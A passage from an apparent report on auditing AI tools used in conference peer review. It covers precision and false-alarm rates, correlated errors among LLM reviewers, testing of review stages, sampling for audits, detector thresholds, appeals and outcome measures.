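| 5% | 400 | 475 | 46% | 146 | 22 minutes |
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% | 96 | 72 minutes |
| 0.1% | 8 | 500 | 2% | 85 | 11 hours |

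For rare flaws, the work hardly shrinks because nearly all the warnings come from sound papers.

This happens with real checks too. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, searched for invented references in papers from three language technology conferences. Their program flagged 1,035 papers from 2024 and 1,915 from 2025. They looked up the suspicious references by hand and confirmed an invented one in 20 of the flagged papers from 2024 and 275 of those from 2025. Precision rose from 1.9% to 14.4% because many more papers contained invented references, not because the program had improved. If the unflagged papers were all sound, its false-alarm rate was about 14% in 2024 and 16% in 2025.

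### Setting the bar for a warning

A venue can raise precision by acting only on stronger evidence. Sakai and colleagues counted how many suspicious references each flagged paper had. The hours in this table are again based on an illustrative ten minutes per paper.

| Suspicious references required | Papers flagged | Confirmed cases | Precision | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 2,950 | 295 | 10% | 492 |
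| 2 or more | 694 | 172 | 25% | 116 |
| 3 or more | 168 | 96 | 57% | 28 |
| 4 or more | 77 | 59 | 77% | 13 |

Requiring four suspicious references saves nearly all the work but finds only a fifth of the known cases. Lowering the threshold from two to one finds 123 more cases but takes about three hours of work for each, so a conference that depends on volunteers might reasonably require two. Sakai and colleagues advise against immediate penalties even in confirmed cases, because authors may have copied a faulty entry from Google Scholar or a reference manager.

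Some false warnings come from the database, not the tool. Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Our Foundations*, compared references in computing education papers with the ACM Digital Library's records and found 1,278 apparent author errors. In 450 cases, their program had matched the reference to the wrong work. Of the other 828, 229 were correct in the paper and wrong only in the library's data, and 188 were acceptable variants. Only 225 had author errors that deserved further investigation. The coders had to open the papers' PDFs to find this out, and would have had to even with a better LLM.

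### The cost of checking a full AI review

The criticisms in an AI review also need checking. In the study of *Nature*-family papers, 86.2% of GPT-5.2's criticisms were correct. If a review makes five criticisms and errors are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong is:

1 − 0.862⁵ ≈ 0.52

If errors are independent, the chance that at least one of five criticisms is wrong is about 33% for the top-rated human reviewers, who were right 92.3% of the time. For fifteen criticisms by GPT-5.2, the chance is about 89%.

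Errors probably aren't independent, since an agent that has lost track of an appendix may make several false claims about it. Errors would then be concentrated in fewer reviews, but the average would still be about 0.7 wrong criticisms per review.

The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study spent about seven minutes on each rating, with an item rated by two people counted as two ratings, so it is plausible to allow ten minutes per criticism. Checking all five would then take 50 minutes per paper, over a quarter of the three hours that a full human review might take. For 10,000 papers, the total would be more than 8,000 hours. An area chair could save most of this time by checking only the criticisms that would change the recommendation and letting authors dispute the rest.

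### Why extra AI reviewers add less and less

A conference might try to filter out mistakes by running several AI reviewers and trusting what they agree on. For *n* equally accurate reviewers whose errors have a correlation of *r*, the number of independent reviewers who would be equally reliable on average is:

effective number = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

This follows from the formula for the variance of an average score. If *r* = 0.6, three reviewers count as 3/2.2, or about 1.4, independent reviewers, and ten count as about 1.6. The number can never exceed 1/0.6, or about 1.7, however many reviewers the conference adds.

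A correlation of 0.6 is realistic for leading models, at least on other tasks. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two responses to a prompt. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.56 on one dataset and 0.60 on another, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. Errors were about as correlated between models from different companies as between models from the same one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher correlations within companies, but also among more accurate models. Picking the three best models may therefore be a poor way to get independent opinions.

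*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of that quality would almost never all be wrong together. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy.

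A higher effective number doesn't guarantee better decisions. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to six leading ones, the effective number rose from 1.88 to 3.83, but a majority vote of all eleven was right on 91.5% of the pairs, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. None of these experiments involved peer review, so a venue would have to measure *r* on its own papers.

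Extra AI reviewers are more useful for finding errors than for voting on them. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) got a similar result with papers from eight fields. One reviewing system caught 71.6% of planted errors with its best model and 83.3% when the errors caught by six models were combined.

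Pooling also combines the systems' false alarms, which neither study measured. The eleven systems in Litvak's results made 3,641 comments on the ten papers, or 364 per paper, including duplicates. In the illustrative conference, three independent checks, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would together flag about 14% of sound papers. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, such as a deleted statement that the authors had reported all their measures. Venues should therefore ask human reviewers to look for what a paper leaves out.

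### Testing the stages of a review separately

A full AI review combines several tasks, and a venue may want to keep some and drop others. *Beyond Final Decisions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that divides a review into a summary, a critique, suggestions and a decision, and tests each separately. The benchmark takes its human summaries, critiques and suggestions from existing review records, and uses the reviewed paper's abstract where a reviewer wrote no summary.

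The researchers asked models to accept or reject papers based on different material. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-14B, their main model, on ICLR papers. The score runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to identifying accepted and rejected papers.

| What the model saw | Score for its decisions |
|---|---|
| The paper alone | 0.28 |
| The human summary, critique and suggestions | 0.72 |
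| Its own summary, critique and suggestions | 0.56 |
| The paper and its own summary, critique and suggestions | 0.29 |

The model would have scored 0.28 by accepting every paper. Its own notes helped a good deal, but the benefit almost disappeared when it also saw the paper.

An LLM judge also rated from 1 to 5 how well each stage followed from the previous ones. The critiques fitted the summaries (about 4) and the suggestions addressed the critiques (about 5), but the critiques and suggestions hardly supported the decisions (1.3 to 1.4). A model that lists a paper's weaknesses and then accepts it anyway would produce scores like these. A venue that read only the critique and suggestions would have seen no sign of the problem.

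The stages can also be consistent with each other and still be wrong. The model's critiques matched less than 1% of the specific weaknesses in the human reviews, though the matching relied on shared words and would have missed many paraphrases. The advantage of the human notes is also partly circular, because human criticisms had helped determine the decisions. All six models tested are old or small by the standards of late 2026, so the method is more useful to a venue than the scores.

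A venue could test an AI reviewer by replacing one stage of its review at a time with a human version. If the AI makes good suggestions when it starts from a human critique but poor ones when it starts from its own, the critique is the weak stage. The venue could then use the tool to propose remedies for problems that human reviewers have found, and drop its other uses.

### Auditing a tool

Before relying on a tool, a venue can run it on one round of submissions without showing anyone the results. People then check a random sample of the flagged papers to estimate precision. To estimate precision *p* to within a margin *d*, with 95% confidence, they need to check about this many warnings:

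*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

For an expected precision of 90% and a margin of five percentage points, a venue needs to check *n* = 139 warnings, which takes about 23 hours at ten minutes each. If precision turns out to be near 46%, the same margin requires 382 warnings.

The formula assumes that the warnings are independent, so a venue should ideally draw each one from a different paper. *To Err Is Human* based its precision estimate on 316 warnings from only 60 papers, all of which had at least one warning of a potentially serious mistake, so precision could be different for papers with only minor warnings. The study's own researchers checked the warnings, but a venue should use people with no stake in the tool. At least some of the warnings should each have two checkers, because even specialists in the study of *Nature*-family papers disagreed about correctness in one case out of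 seven.

People also need to check a random sample of unflagged papers, mixed with some flagged ones so that they don't assume every paper is free of the flaw. This is harder than checking flagged papers because each check takes longer without a warning that points to the right page, and few unflagged papers have the flaw. In the illustrative conference, only 100 of the 9,125 unflagged papers have it, so a sample of 139 would contain one or two. If the checkers found none, the tool could still have missed about 200 flawed papers, and its sensitivity could be as low as 67%.

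Planted errors are an easier way to estimate sensitivity. *To Err Is Human* used 90 of them, and its tool caught 67% of mathematical errors and 54% of wrong cross-references. As Litvak points out, nobody knows how closely planted errors resemble real ones. Papers with known natural errors avoid that problem, but they are scarce. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) tested the tool on 26 papers with 29 known errors in equations or proofs, and a person audited every automatic grade.

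The venue must also measure how often a tool catches the problem the venue cares about. Agarwal and colleagues report that ICML's hidden marker worked more than 80% of the time with most LLMs. However, it probably caught a far smaller share of the reviewers who broke the ban.

### Results by field and author group

A tool can perform acceptably on average but badly for one group. Suppose a check gives 800 warnings about machine learning papers with 95% precision and 200 about social science papers with 70% precision. Overall precision is 90%, but 30% of the warnings about social science papers are wrong.

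To see whether the tool is fair, the venue should compare false-alarm rates as well as precision across groups of authors. Precision can differ between two groups just because the flaw is more common in one of them. A higher false-alarm rate for one group means its authors face more suspicion for equally sound work. The groups might include authors who write in a second language, or those from countries whose journals the databases cover poorly.

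Each group needs its own sample, and sampling 139 warnings from each of ten groups would require more warnings than the illustrative check produces. The venue should therefore choose a few important groups in advance and check every warning in the smallest ones.

### When to test again

A venue should repeat the audit whenever the model changes, though it may be hard to tell when that happens. Litvak notes that providers update some models without changing their names, and that the two commercial reviewing tools in the study had no visible version numbers. A newer version isn't necessarily better at the task. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 59 of the planted errors and Opus 4.8 caught 52, although a gap that small could be due to chance.

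Changing the prompt or settings can also change a tool's results. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two older models caught 12.1% of errors with an ordinary prompt and 22.2% with one that told them to verify the paper's claims. NeurIPS used Pangram, an AI-text detector, to check submissions to its 2026 track for position papers. Pangram gave 42.7% of the papers a score of at least 90% when it examined passages of 250 to 350 words, but only 12.7% when the passages were about 100 words (NeurIPS, 2026).

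A fixed set of papers with confirmed answers makes repeat tests quick. The venue should keep the set private so that developers can't tune a tool to it, and add a fresh sample each year in case the base rate has changed. For AI-text detection, papers that predate ChatGPT are a convenient control. NeurIPS ran Pangram on 159 such papers from 2022 and none scored 50% or more, but a sample of that size can't rule out a false-alarm rate of nearly 2%.

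### Switching a tool off

Before seeing the results, a venue should set the precision below which it will switch off a check. If verifying a warning takes *c* minutes and finding a real flaw is worth *v* minutes of volunteers' time, the check is worth running only if its precision is above *c*/*v*. For example, if *c* is 10 and *v* is 60, the threshold is about 17%. At that threshold, the check in the first table should stay on if 5% of papers have the flaw and be switched off if only 1% do.

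This calculation leaves out the harm to wrongly accused authors, so it suits only advisory tools. When warnings can lead to rejection, a person should confirm each one, and the venue should apply the threshold to the mistakes that remain after that check.

The venue also has to allow for sampling error when it applies the threshold. If 90% of 139 warnings were correct, the true precision is probably between 85% and 95%. A venue could keep an advisory tool unless the whole range is below the threshold, but drop a tool that can lead to penalties unless the whole range is above it. Someone also needs the authority to switch the tool off during a reviewing cycle.

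### Appeals

NeurIPS required its position papers to be substantially human-written and rejected 178 submissions, 18.4% of the total, with no ordinary right of appeal. For 77 of them, a Pangram score of at least 90% was enough. For another 123 papers, authors could submit evidence, such as a version history showing the text before and after AI editing.

NeurIPS reserved appeals for cases where its evidence was strong but not decisive. This saves work, but if the detector systematically gives high scores to a certain kind of human writing, the authors it harms most can't appeal. A venue should also announce before the submission deadline what evidence it will accept, because authors can't produce a version history they didn't keep.

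In a fair appeal process, authors would see the flagged passage and the reason for the warning, and someone who didn't confirm the original warning would decide the case. The venue can add successful appeals to its audit, but these will undercount false alarms because some wronged authors won't appeal.

### Outcomes to measure

Satisfaction is the easiest outcome to measure, but it shows little about whether a tool works. Nguyen and colleagues report that users of a public AI reviewing tool liked its comments 1.44 times as often as they disliked them, and complained mostly about false alarms and trivial points. Those votes don't show how many comments were right, and people tend to favor longer text. Four other outcomes are more informative.

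| Outcome | How a venue could measure it |
|---|---|
| Errors caught | Count confirmed errors that no human reviewer raised and that people learned of before the decision |
| Papers improved | Have experts compare submitted and final versions without knowing which authors had the tool's comments |
| Reviewer time | Log the time people spend on reviewing and on checking the tool's output |
| Harm | Count false criticisms that the area chair relied on |

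A venue has to count the time of everyone involved. If a tool saves three reviewers ten minutes each but adds 50 minutes of checking for the area chair, the conference spends 20 more minutes on each paper.

A venue needs a comparison group to credit any of these outcomes to the tool. It can assign the tool to papers at random and have people assess the results without knowing which papers had it, as NeurIPS does in its experiment on AI-assisted reviewing. Suppose 20% of accepted papers normally contain a serious error and the venue hopes to reduce this to 15%. It would need about 900 accepted papers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. A large conference can reach that number in one year, but a small journal would have to pool its data with others or limit itself to narrow checks whose warnings an editor can confirm one by one.
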